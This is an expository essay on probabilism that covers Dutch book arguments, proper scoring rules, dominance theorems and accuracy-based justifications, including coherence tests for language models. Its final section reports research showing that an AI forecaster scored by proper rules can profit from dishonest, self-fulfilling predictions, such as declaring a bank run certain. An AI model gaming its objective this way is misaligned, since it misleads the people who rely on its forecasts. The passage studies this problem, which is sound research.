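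Another objection is that the value an agent places on a bet depends on its preferences, while the argument is meant to be about belief. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, doubts that preferences belong in the study of rational belief. In earlier work, which Hájek quotes, Christensen considered an agent that is more confident of P than of "P or Q". The agent has made an intellectual mistake, and it seems odd to locate that mistake in its preferences about bets.

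Christensen tried to remove preferences from the argument by imagining simple agents that value only money and value every dollar equally. If such an agent's beliefs mark as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose money, he argued, those beliefs must be defective, and they would be defective in any agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the argument shows only that the simple agent's beliefs are defective in combination with its preferences. The same beliefs might be harmless in an agent with other preferences.

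The encyclopedia settles on a more modest version of the argument. Suppose an agent uses its credences to calculate the expected value of each option, in units that measure what it values. If those credences are incoherent, the agent will judge each of several bets to be fair even though together they guarantee it a loss. Its way of evaluating options is therefore self-defeating, and we can tell this from its credences alone, without knowing how any bet turns out or what the agent values. This is a real defect in such an agent, even if it never meets a bookmaker. But the encyclopedia finds little reason to think that every set of credences must be used to evaluate options.

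Conflicting valuations must also belong to one agent to show irrationality. Christensen pointed out that an opponent can make a Dutch book against a husband and wife with different credences by buying a bet from one and selling it to the other at a higher price, though neither spouse is irrational. Andrews sees a similar issue with language models, which can answer as different characters depending on the prompt. It is unclear why probabilities given in different roles should agree, so he suggests giving the model one fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role.

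## Proper scoring rules and dominated forecasts

De Finetti came to have misgivings about using bets to measure belief. As Schervish and colleagues recount, he worried that an agent's quotients might reflect its guesses about the opponent who sets the stakes as well as its own credences. In his alternative, which has no opponent, the agent reports a probability and receives a penalty that depends only on the report and on whether the event occurs.

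### Penalties that make honesty the best report

A scoring rule is a formula for this penalty. It has two parts, one for the case where the event occurs and one for the case where it doesn't. If an agent has credence p and reports q, its expected penalty is

p × (penalty for q if the event occurs) + (1 − p) × (penalty for q if it doesn't)

A scoring rule is proper if, for every degree of belief p, reporting q = p minimizes the expected penalty calculated using p. It is strictly proper if every other report makes that expected penalty larger. A rule whose penalty is always zero is proper, because an honest report does as well as any other, but it gives no incentive to report honestly.

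For a single event, the Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the event occurs and q² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent's report doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only if q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) give the example of an agent with credence 0.6, which expects a penalty of 0.24 if it reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if it reports 0.65. The difference is the square of 0.05, so a small misreport raises the expected penalty very little.

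The logarithmic rule charges −ln q if the event occurs and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to q is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

This derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected penalty falls until q reaches p and then rises. If p is 0 or 1, the expected penalty is lowest at that end of the scale. The logarithmic rule is therefore strictly proper too.

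The two rules penalize confident errors very differently. If an event occurs, the logarithmic penalty is 2.3 for a report of 0.1, 4.6 for 0.01 and 6.9 for 0.001, and it is infinite for a report of 0. The Brier penalty for one event never exceeds 1 and is nearly the same for reports of 0.01 (0.980) and 0.001 (0.998). Under the logarithmic rule, an agent with nonzero credence in an event should never report 0, and one confident error can outweigh a long run of good forecasts. Predd and colleagues point out that a strictly proper rule can give an infinite penalty only to a wrong report of 0 or 1. If a report of 0.3 could incur an infinite penalty, an agent with credence 0.3 would expect an infinite penalty for reporting honestly.

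Absolute error, the plain distance between report and outcome, looks like an equally natural penalty. But its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

which is a straight line in q. If p is above 0.5, the line slopes downwards and the best report is 1. If p is below 0.5, the best report is 0. Only an agent with a credence of exactly 0.5 has no reason to exaggerate, and for that agent all reports are equally good.

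A reward for correctness alone has the same effect. Under such a reward, an agent earns a point only if its report equals the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. An agent with credence 0.6 can never earn the point by reporting 0.6, but it expects to earn it 60% of the time by reporting 1. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), describes this as the difference between a guess and an estimate. 1/4 is a good estimate for the claim that the top card of a shuffled deck is a spade, but the only sensible guesses are 0 and 1. A milder version counts a report as correct if it is on the right side of 0.5. This version is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.6 and 0.99 always earn the same reward.

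An agent with credence 0.6 expects these penalties:

| Rule | Reports 0.6 | Reports 0.65 | Reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.2400 | 0.2425 | 0.4000 |
| Logarithmic | 0.6730 | 0.6784 | infinite |
| Absolute error | 0.4800 | 0.4700 | 0.4000 |
| Penalty of 1 unless the report equals the outcome | 1 | 1 | 0.4000 |

Joyce notes that the square is the only power of the error that gives a strictly proper rule. An agent with credence 0.9 minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 0.75 if the penalty is the cube of the error, and about 0.99 if it is the error to the power of 1.5.

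### Expected penalties and guaranteed ones

Propriety is about what a coherent agent should report. The expected penalty above weights the two outcomes by p and 1 − p, so it assumes, as Hedden found the betting argument does, that credences in an event and its negation add up to 1. An agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.7 in not-A could instead weight the Brier penalties by 0.6 and 0.7. Its best report for A would then be about 0.46, the same as its fair price in Hedden's calculation. Propriety doesn't determine which weights such an agent should use.

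Dominance needs no expectations. One forecast dominates another if its total penalty is lower in every atom. If the agent reports 0.6 for A and 0.7 for not-A, a rival forecast of 0.45 and 0.55 dominates its report:

| Total Brier penalty | A occurs | A does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65 | 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45 |
| Reports 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

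The rival does better by 0.045 in both cases, so before we know whether A is true, we can tell that the original forecast was needlessly inaccurate.

We can find the rival geometrically by plotting the forecast as the point (0.6, 0.7) and the atoms as (1, 0), where A occurs, and (0, 1), where it doesn't. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the atom that occurs. The coherent forecasts lie on the line segment between the two atoms, and the rival, (0.45, 0.55), is the point on that segment nearest to the forecast. The line from the forecast to the rival meets the segment at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the forecast's squared distance to either atom therefore exceeds the rival's by 0.045, the squared distance between the two forecasts.

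With more events, the angle at the nearest coherent forecast can be wider than a right angle. Call the incoherent forecast f, the nearest coherent forecast g and any atom m. Then

|m − f|² = |m − g|² + 2(g − f)·(m − g) + |g − f|²

The proof of de Finetti's betting theorem showed that the middle term is never negative, so g's penalty is lower than f's by at least |g − f|² in every atom. For the earlier forecast of 0.5 for snow and 0.4 for precipitation, the nearest coherent forecast is 0.45 for both. Switching to that forecast lowers the penalty from 0.41 to 0.405 on a dry day, from 0.61 to 0.505 on a rainy day and from 0.61 to 0.605 on a snowy day.

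Strict propriety implies the other half of the result, that no rival dominates a coherent forecast. A coherent forecast agrees with some probability distribution, and under that distribution any other forecast has a higher expected penalty. Every rival must therefore have a higher penalty than the coherent forecast in at least one atom.

### The theorem for other scoring rules

Predd and colleagues proved that the same holds for a large family of rules. Suppose an agent gives probabilities for a finite list of events, a continuous and strictly proper rule scores each one, and the total penalty is the sum. Then:

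- If the forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every atom.
- If the forecast is coherent, every other forecast has a higher penalty in at least one atom.

The proof replaces squared distance with a quantity that suits the scoring rule. Let G(p) be the expected penalty of an agent that has credence p and reports p. For the Brier score, G(p) is p(1 − p), a curve that peaks at p = 0.5. If the report is fixed at q while the credence p varies, the expected penalty is a straight line, because it is p times one constant plus 1 − p times another. The line touches the curve at p = q, and strict propriety means that it lies above the curve everywhere else, so it is the tangent at q.

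The gap between the tangent and the curve at p is the extra penalty that an agent with credence p expects if it reports q. Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it is (q − p)², and for the logarithmic rule it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Unlike a distance, the gap can change if we swap p and q. Conversely, any smooth curve that bends downwards throughout gives a strictly proper rule. The penalty for a report q is the height of the tangent at q, taken at p = 1 if the event occurs and at p = 0 if it doesn't. There are therefore infinitely many strictly proper rules.

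Write D(y, f) for the sum of these gaps over all the events, with y in place of the credences and f in place of the reports. If a perfect forecast has a penalty of zero, the total penalty for f in an atom m is D(m, f). The proof then follows the geometric argument closely:

1. Among the coherent forecasts, exactly one, g, makes D(g, f) as small as possible.
2. Take a small step from g towards any atom m. The new point is also coherent, so its divergence from f can't be smaller. The initial rate of change works out to be D(m, f) − D(g, f) − D(m, g), so this quantity is not negative.
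3. It follows that D(m, g) is at most D(m, f) − D(g, f). Since f is incoherent, D(g, f) is positive, and g has a lower penalty than f in every atom.

Rules with infinite penalties need a separate argument for forecasts that contain a 0 or a 1, which Predd and colleagues also give.

The space of possibilities can be infinite as long as the list of events is finite, because finitely many events divide the space into finitely many atoms. The scoring rule can also differ from event to event. The rules must be strictly proper, because under a rule that gives every forecast a penalty of zero, no forecast dominates any other.

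The theorem compares only forecasts for the same list of events. A forecast of 0.5 for both A and not-A has a total Brier penalty of 0.5, and an agent could halve that penalty by not forecasting not-A. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them doesn't solve the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) points out, an agent could then get a perfect score by forecasting only an event that must occur.

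### Rules that jump and rules that don't add up

Some scoring rules penalize a forecast as a whole instead of adding up penalties for each event. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, proved that incoherent forecasts are still dominated under such a rule if it is strictly proper and its penalties for coherent forecasts change continuously. Michael Nielsen found a different proof at about the same time. These proofs show that the dominance result doesn't depend on adding up penalties. That assumption might look like another form of the package principle, which the betting argument needed to add up the values of separate bets.

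The continuity assumption is harder to drop. Predd and colleagues left open whether their theorem needed it, and Schervish and colleagues showed that without it, an incoherent forecast may have no coherent forecast that dominates it. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, gives a simple discontinuous rule for two atoms, in which higher scores are better. A coherent forecast that gives the first atom a probability of at least 0.5 scores between 1.71 and 2 if that atom occurs, but no more than 0.71 if the other one does. The scores are reversed for a forecast that favours the second atom.

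We can extend this rule by awarding an incoherent forecast 1.2 points in either atom. The extended rule still gives coherent agents a reason to be honest, because each expects at least 1.207 points from its own forecast. But no coherent forecast dominates the incoherent one, because every coherent forecast scores 0.71 or less in one atom.

The result holds again if rival forecasts can be randomised. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between a forecast of exactly 0.5 and one that barely favours the second atom scores about 1.207 on average in each atom, which beats 1.2. Schervish and colleagues proved that, for additive strictly proper rules, randomised rivals of this kind are enough to restore the result under mild conditions, even if the rule has jumps.

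Pruss identified exactly which rules guarantee a coherent rival without a coin toss. If all scores are finite, the condition is that the scores of coherent forecasts have no gap like the one in his example, where mixtures of scores reach a region that no single coherent forecast comes close to. Continuous rules meet this condition, and so do some discontinuous ones, such as a continuous rule with an added infinite penalty for giving probability 0 to the atom that occurs. Pruss finds such a penalty somewhat reasonable, because an agent that starts with a credence of 0 in the truth can never recover by updating on evidence to which it gave a positive probability.

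### From inaccuracy to irrationality

Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), argued that Dutch books are the wrong kind of reason to obey the probability axioms, because they appeal to practical losses and the axioms are supposed to govern belief. He proposed to derive the axioms from accuracy instead. A credence in a true claim is more accurate the closer it is to 1, and a credence in a false claim is more accurate the closer it is to 0. In its current form, the argument runs as follows:

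- A reasonable measure of the inaccuracy of a set of credences is continuous and strictly proper.
- On any such measure, some coherent set of credences is more accurate than a given incoherent set in every atom, and no rival dominates that coherent set.
- It is irrational to have credences if a rival dominates them and nothing dominates the rival.

The argument concludes that incoherent credences are irrational. Its last premise requires an undominated rival because a choice can be dominated without being irrational. If someone offers to pay you any whole number of dollars you name, every number is worse than the next one up, but it would be unfair to call you irrational for naming one you could have improved on.

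Joyce treats the scoring rule as a tool with which a third party can judge how good an agent's credences are, not as an incentive. He stresses that believers don't choose their credences to minimise a penalty, and may not choose them at all. The objection that nobody has to bet doesn't apply here, because an agent that refuses every bet can still have inaccurate credences.

Two of the axioms require almost no assumptions about the measure. If an agent has a credence of 0.9 in an event that must occur, 0.95 is closer to the truth in every atom. Likewise, raising a credence below 0 halfway to 0 brings it closer to the truth whatever happens. Only the addition axiom requires trade-offs between credences, and these depend on how the measure penalises errors of different sizes.

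The premise about dominance assumes that the agent's credences don't affect the events. Suppose a mind-reader controls whether X is true. If your credences are 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, he makes X true. If you have any other credences, he makes X false when your credence in X is above 0.5 and true when it isn't. With the first pair, which is incoherent, your Brier penalty is 0.05. The pair 0.85 and 0.15 would have a lower penalty than the first pair whether X were true or false, but if you adopted it, the mind-reader would make X false and your penalty would be 1.445. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, another leading defender of the accuracy argument, accept that the argument doesn't apply in such cases.

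### Different rules, different rivals

For any incoherent set of credences, the theorem guarantees that each measure of accuracy has some alternative that scores better, but it doesn't guarantee that a single alternative scores better on every measure. Aaron Bronfman argued that this undermines the case for giving up incoherent credences.

Suppose one measure counts the squared error on A twice and the error on not-A once, while another does the reverse. Both are strictly proper. For credences of 0.6 and 0.7, the nearest coherent rivals are different:

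| Credences in A and not-A | A counts double: A occurs / doesn't | Not-A counts double: A occurs / doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 1.14 / 0.54 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.08 / 0.48 | 1.08 / 0.48 |

The pair 0.5 and 0.5 dominates the original pair on the first measure, but does worse on the second if A is false. The pair 0.4 and 0.6 dominates the original on the second measure, but does worse on the first if A is true. No pair of credences dominates the original on both measures. If both are legitimate, an agent that switches to either of these pairs risks making its credences less accurate by a legitimate measure, so it may reasonably prefer to keep its original credences.

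It would be odd to weight accuracy about A twice as heavily as accuracy about its negation, and ordinary scoring rules often agree more closely on which forecasts dominate others. The pair 0.45 and 0.55 dominates the original pair on both the Brier score and the logarithmic rule. On the logarithmic rule, it lowers the penalty from 1.71 to 1.60 if A occurs and from 1.27 to 1.20 if it doesn't. But the accuracy argument has to work for every incoherent agent and every measure that meets its conditions for being reasonable.

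Joyce's objection to incoherent credences, that they are dominated on every reasonable measure, provides a partial answer. An agent can know that its credences are defective without knowing which measure is correct, but this doesn't tell it what to replace them with.

Pettigrew's work offers a more direct solution, which is to reduce the number of legitimate measures. In 2010, he and Hannes Leitgeb argued that the Brier score is the only acceptable one, because the others can lead an agent into a kind of rational dilemma. If they are right, there is only one set of dominating rivals and the problem disappears. But most accuracy arguments now assume only strict propriety, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* notes, and so cannot use this answer. A weaker assumption would also work, namely that each agent has one measure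 of its own. The agent then has no reason to worry that a rival might do badly on somebody else's.

Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a related difficulty that arises even with a single measure. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and your credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair that dominates yours on the Brier score has a credence other than 0.7 in heads, so to adopt any of them you would have to give up the one credence that your evidence clearly supports. Keeping 0.7 in heads and lowering your credence in tails to 0.3 would make your credences coherent, but the new pair wouldn't dominate the old one, because it is less accurate if the coin lands tails.

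### Does strict propriety assume the axioms?

A strictly proper scoring rule must give every coherent set of credences the best expected score, as calculated from those credences, but it need not do the same for incoherent ones. Someone who doubts the probability axioms may suspect that this difference in treatment builds the conclusion into the measure.

The choice of measure matters. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2002), Maher rejected two of the axioms that Joyce had originally used to characterise accuracy, and argued that Joyce's case failed without them. Maher also thought absolute error was a plausible measure of inaccuracy, partly because people use it in everyday tasks such as averaging students' grades. Joyce later conceded that some of his original axioms were poorly justified.

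Joyce replied with the example of a fair die. A credence of 1/6 in each face seems clearly right. Its total absolute error is about 1.67 however the die lands, while a credence of 0 in every face has a total error of only 1. On this measure, being certain that the die will show no face is guaranteed to be more accurate than having the right credences. The Brier score reverses the order, giving 0.83 for the credences of 1/6 and 1 for the credences of 0, where lower is better. Joyce's reply assumes only that these particular credences are rational, not that all rational credences are coherent.

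Joyce generalises from the die to strict propriety in two steps. First, for any coherent set of credences, an agent could have evidence that the objective chances are exactly those numbers, and no other evidence. Those credences would then be the right ones, so no acceptable measure should rule them out in advance. Second, if a measure made an agent expect some other credences to be more accurate than its own, the agent would have a reason not to rely on what it believes. Joyce compares this to the paradox of someone who believes "X, but I don't believe X". An acceptable measure therefore can't put an agent in this position when its credences are the right ones. Together, the two steps imply that, under an acceptable measure, an agent with coherent credences must expect those credences to be the most accurate.

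This argument assumes only that coherent credences are sometimes permissible and concludes that incoherent ones never are, so it is not circular. Hájek has criticised it, and Pettigrew has defended it. Pettigrew has also tried to derive strict propriety from an account of what accuracy is, using an idea of Ramsey's that connects accuracy with calibration. Premises about calibration need care, however. Joyce declined to use the principle that an agent with the same credence in each of several claims should expect that proportion of them to be true, because it is too close to the addition axiom. Exactly one of Y and not-Y is true, so the principle immediately rules out a credence of 0.45 in both.

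A critic can still ask why a measure may rule out credences of 0.6 and 0.7 in advance if it may not rule out 0.4 and 0.6. Every continuous, strictly proper measure rules out 0.6 and 0.7, because the theorem guarantees that some rival pair dominates them. Joyce argues that a measure should not rule out 0.4 and 0.6, since those could be the chances. To defend 0.6 and 0.7 in the same way, the critic would need a situation in which they were the right credences, such as one in which the chances themselves broke the addition axiom. Joyce thinks it unlikely that chances could do so, though he acknowledges that some philosophers have disagreed.

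## Where the two coherence tests agree and where they part

The betting test and the scoring test reject the same finite sets of numbers. An opponent can make a Dutch book against an agent's betting quotients if and only if some rival set dominates the same numbers read as forecasts. De Finetti proved this for the Brier score in *Theory of Probability* by showing that both tests reject exactly the incoherent sets.

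A short calculation also connects the tests directly. Let p be the agent's list of numbers, q a rival list, and m an atom's list of 1s and 0s. Suppose an opponent bets against the agent and sets its stake on each event equal to q − p. Multiplying out the squares gives

|m − p|² − |m − q|² = 2(q − p)·(m − p) − |q − p|²

The left side is the amount by which the rival q lowers the Brier penalty, and (q − p)·(m − p) is the opponent's profit. If q dominates p, the left side is positive in every atom, so the profit is too. The opponent can therefore make a Dutch book against p by using q − p as the stakes.

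Conversely, suppose an opponent with stakes b makes a profit of at least t > 0 in every atom. If the agent changes its forecast from p to p + sb, with s > 0, its penalty falls by at least 2st − s²|b|², which is positive when s is below 2t/|b|². So the stakes in any Dutch book give a direction in which the agent can move its forecast and be certain of a lower penalty.

### How far the equivalence extends

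In 2009 Schervish and colleagues extended the equivalence to other strictly proper rules, which can again differ from event to event. The agent can give infinitely many forecasts, some of them conditional, provided that each Dutch book or rival involves only finitely many. A forecast of snow given precipitation incurs a penalty only if there is precipitation, just as the matching bet is cancelled if the day is dry.

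The agent with quotients of 0.4 for precipitation, 0.1 for snow and 0.5 for snow given precipitation broke the product rule and lost 0.1 in every atom. A rival that obeys the rule dominates the same numbers:

| Precipitation, snow, snow given precipitation | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.620 | 1.420 |
| 0.375, 0.165, 0.44 | 0.168 | 0.611 | 1.401 |

The scoring rules must give penalties that have a lower limit and that approach their minimum without a jump as the report approaches the truth. Schervish and colleagues give an example in which a penalty does jump. Suppose the Brier score applies to A, but the rule for not-A works differently. If A occurs, it gives no penalty for a report of 0 and a penalty of at least 1 for any report above 0. If not-A occurs, it gives an infinite penalty for a report of 0. An agent that reports 0.5 for A and 0 for not-A is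 incoherent, and its total penalty is 0.25 if A occurs. A rival can beat 0.25 only by also reporting 0 for not-A, but then it has the same infinite penalty if not-A occurs, so no rival does better in both cases.

Jumps elsewhere are less serious. For example, one rule adds 0.5 to the Brier penalty whenever a report is on the wrong side of 0.5. Under this rule, reports of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for not-A have total penalties of 1.15 if A occurs and 0.95 if it doesn't. Reports of 0.55 and 0.65 lower these to 1.125 and 0.925, so they dominate the original pair and the two tests still agree. But the better pair is also incoherent, and no coherent pair dominates the original.

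Even under the Brier score, the right correction depends on which forecasts are corrected together. In another example from Schervish and colleagues, exactly one of A, B and C will occur. The agent gives probability 1 to C and 0.1 to "A or B", which add up to 1.1. Any rival that dominates this pair must give "A or B" less than 0.1. The agent also gives 1 to A and 0.1 to "B or C", so any rival that dominates this second pair must give "B or C" less than 0.1. No coherent forecast can do both, because at least one of "A or B" and "B or C" must occur, so their probabilities must add up to at least 1.

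### Which set of numbers is worse?

The tests agree on which sets of degrees of belief are incoherent, but they can disagree about which of two sets is more incoherent. The betting test measures incoherence by the arbitrage profit. A natural counterpart for the scoring test is the largest reduction in the total Brier penalty that a rival forecast can guarantee in every atom. The minimax argument that Andrews and Sarkar used for the arbitrage profit also shows that this reduction equals the squared distance to the nearest coherent forecast, which is the sum of the squared gaps on all the events. The arbitrage profit depends only on the largest gap.

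The following figures are a worked example, not a published result. In each row, exactly one of the events must occur.

| Stated probabilities | Sum | Arbitrage profit | Guaranteed Brier reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two events at 0.6 each | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.0200 |
| Four events at 0.33 each | 1.32 | 0.08 | 0.0256 |

In the first row, the nearest coherent forecast lowers both numbers by 0.10, and the squared changes add up to 0.02. In the second row, it lowers four numbers by 0.08 each, and the squared changes add up to 0.0256. The four-event forecast is therefore worse by Brier reduction, although the two-event forecast is worse by arbitrage profit.

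This reversal depends on adding up the Brier penalties. If we average them instead, the reductions are 0.0100 and 0.0064, and both measures rank the two-event forecast as worse. But a reversal can also occur between forecasts for the same number of events, and averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose a model gives probabilities for A, not-A, B and not-B, where A and B are unrelated. In the first case, the A pair adds up to 1.20 and the B pair to 1.00, while in the second, both pairs add up to 1.16. The arbitrage profit is larger in the first case (0.10 against 0.08), but the total Brier reduction is larger in the second (0.0256 against 0.0200).

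An opponent with a limited total stake puts all of it on the worst pair and ignores the other. Andrews and Sarkar observe the same thing for questions on two stocks, where the arbitrage profit for both sets together is the larger of the two separate profits. The Brier reduction instead adds up the faults, so many small ones can outweigh one large one.

Averaging has its own drawback, because coherent answers to unrelated questions can hide a fault. Suppose a tester starts with the two events at 0.6 and adds 18 unrelated questions that the model answers coherently. The average Brier reduction falls from 0.01 to 0.001, although the original fault is still there. The arbitrage profit stays at 0.10, and Andrews and Sarkar note that adding events can never lower it.

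Scoring rules can also disagree about which agent is more incoherent. An agent that gives 0.9 to an event that must occur allows an arbitrage profit of 0.10, the same as an agent that gives 0.6 to both A and not-A. Under the Brier score, the guaranteed reduction is 0.01 for the first agent and 0.02 for the second. Under the logarithmic rule, it is about 0.105 for the first and 0.041 for the second, because that rule is much more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1. Anyone who ranks models by incoherence therefore needs a reason for choosing a particular measure. The arbitrage profit suits someone who wants to know how far the worst number must move to make the whole set coherent, and the Brier reduction suits someone who cares about the accuracy lost over all the questions.

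### Infinitely many bets

Suppose someone will pick a positive whole number, and an agent considers every number equally likely. It can't give each number the same positive credence, because enough of those credences would add up to more than 1. It might instead give each number a credence of 0 while being certain that some number will be picked.

De Finetti's theory permits these credences because it requires only finite additivity, meaning that its addition rule covers only finitely many events at a time. Most of modern probability theory also requires countable additivity, which extends the rule to infinite sequences of events. The agent's credences violate countable additivity because infinitely many zeros add up to 0, not 1.

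No finite set of bets makes a Dutch book against this agent. It will sell a bet on any number for nothing, but an opponent who takes bets on the first million numbers gains only if one of those numbers comes up. An opponent who can take a bet on every number at once pays nothing and is certain to win 1. More generally, if the credences add up to some c below 1, the agent is certain to lose 1 − c to such an opponent.

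The same credences fare better as forecasts. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, show that no rival dominates them, even when the Brier penalties for all the numbers count at once. The agent's total penalty is 1 whichever number comes up, because it has an error of 1 on that number and 0 on the rest. Suppose a rival gives probability qₖ to the number k, and let d be the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. If k comes up, the rival's total penalty is

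1 − 2qₖ + d

The rival does better than the agent only if qₖ is more than half of d. If d is finite, the rival's probabilities must shrink towards 0, so only finitely many can be that large, and the rival does strictly worse than the agent on all but finitely many numbers. If d is infinite, the rival's penalty is infinite too.

For example, if a rival gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, d is 1/3. The rival's penalty is 0.33 if the number is 1 and 0.83 if it is 2, but 1.08 if it is 3, and it approaches 1.33 as the number grows.

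The tests differ here because they compare the agent with different alternatives. In the betting test, the alternative is not betting, which pays exactly 0. A forecaster has no such option, because any forecast for all the numbers incurs some penalty.

The general theorem requires the agent's coherent forecasts to give finite expected values to both the sum of all the absolute errors and the total penalty. The scoring rules must also satisfy a "uniform spread" condition, which prevents a sequence of rules from concentrating a fixed amount of sensitivity in ever narrower ranges of reports. Schervish and colleagues give an example in which the rules become steeper without limit and a rival's total penalty is more than 1.5 lower than the agent's whatever happens. Using the Brier score for every event satisfies the uniform spread condition.

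Conditional forecasts remove the advantage of scoring. Schervish and colleagues use an example from the mathematician Lester Dubins, which we can present as a coin toss followed by the choice of a number. If the coin lands heads, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. If it lands tails, every number has probability 0, as before. The agent's credence in heads is 0.5, but its credence in heads given any particular number is 1, because each number has positive probability only if the coin lands heads.

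An opponent buys a bet on heads from the agent for 0.5. For each number, the opponent also sells the agent a bet on heads at a price of 1, which is cancelled unless that number comes up. Exactly one of these conditional bets will stand. The agent then loses 0.5 however the coin lands. If it lands heads, the agent loses 0.5 on the first bet and breaks even on the conditional one. If it lands tails, the agent gains 0.5 on the first bet and loses 1 on the conditional one.

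The same fault now shows up under scoring. The agent's total Brier penalty is 0.25 if the coin lands heads and 1.25 if it lands tails. A rival that gives heads 0.75, both unconditionally and given each number, has penalties of 0.125 and 1.125, each 0.125 lower. This result again depends on the scoring rules being sufficiently alike. If the penalties for the conditional forecasts shrink fast enough as the numbers increase, no rival guarantees an improvement of any fixed size.

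The agent's credence in heads is 0.5, but learning the number, whatever it was, would make the agent certain of heads. Probability theorists call such credences nonconglomerable. Credences that are finitely but not countably additive always have this feature for some infinite list of possibilities, while countably additive credences never have it for any such list. Schervish and colleagues conclude that scoring gives a better account of coherence than betting in one respect, because infinite combinations fail the scoring test only when they involve this feature.

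A defender of betting could reply that infinite packages of bets were always suspect, as the example of Eve and the apple suggested. None of this can affect a test of a language model, because such a test has only finitely many questions.

### Reports that change the outcome

As the mind-reader case showed, the dominance argument can fail if the agent's report affects which atom occurs. For example, a public forecast that a bank will collapse may cause people to withdraw their money. The betting test is less vulnerable to such influence.

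Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to A and 0.9 to not-A. The nearest coherent pair is 0.35 and 0.65:

| | A occurs | A does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty for 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.970 | 0.370 |
| Brier penalty for 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.245 |
| Payoff from buying both bets at 0.6 and 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The coherent pair has a lower penalty in each column. But suppose A will occur if the agent reports the coherent pair and will not occur if it reports the incoherent one. The agent's penalty is then 0.845 for the coherent pair and 0.37 for the incoherent one, so the agent does better by reporting the incoherent pair, even though that pair is dominated.

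The agent is sure to lose money even if it influences whether A occurs. It pays 1.5 for two bets, and exactly one of them will pay 1, so it loses 0.5 either way. We compare this loss with the payoff of 0 from not betting, so we don't have to ask what would have happened if the agent had named other prices. The agent could still have a reason to accept the loss if it cares about A itself and the bets help bring A about.

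The coherent report still has the lower expected penalty when the choice of report only weakly influences whether A happens. If the chance of A is r after the incoherent report and s after the coherent one, the expected penalties are 0.37 + 0.6r and 0.245 + 0.6s. The incoherent report has the lower expected penalty only if s exceeds r by more than 0.125/0.6, or about 21 percentage points.

Influence over the outcome also undermines a scoring rule's incentive for honesty. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this problem for "oracle AI", a proposed kind of system that makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals of its own, and for which a proper scoring rule seems a natural objective. They count a performative forecast, meaning one that affects what it predicts, as honest if it equals the forecaster's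 credence given that it has made that forecast. For example, a forecast of 0.7 is honest if the forecaster thinks the event has a 70% chance once the forecast is public.

Let f(p) be the chance of the event after a report of p. The expected Brier penalty is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²

and its slope is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

When the report is honest, the first term is zero. The second term is zero only if p is 0.5 or a small change in the report has no effect on the event. At any other honest report strictly between 0 and 1, the forecaster can lower its expected penalty by changing its report slightly, which makes the report less accurate but the outcome easier to predict.

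Suppose a report of 0.7 is honest, and each percentage point added to the report raises the chance of the event by 0.2 points. The report with the best expected score is then about 0.767, which raises the chance to about 0.713. Even this modest influence makes the best report about 5 points too high.

Strong influence can have worse effects. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

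f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all honest. An honest report of 0.1 would leave the bank fairly safe, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. But the lowest expected penalty on this formula is 0.054, which the AI gets by reporting that a run is certain. That report makes the chance of a run 94.6%. The logarithmic rule makes a report of 1 too risky, but its best report is still about 0.97.

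No strictly proper rule avoids the problem entirely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for each such rule, the report can influence the event in a way that leaves exactly one honest report but gives some other report a better expected score. This can happen even when the influence is weak enough that any change in the report changes the event's probability by a smaller amount. Under fairly mild assumptions about how patterns of influence arise at random, the report with the best expected score is almost never an honest one strictly between 0 and 1. In simulations with the Brier score, errors above 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

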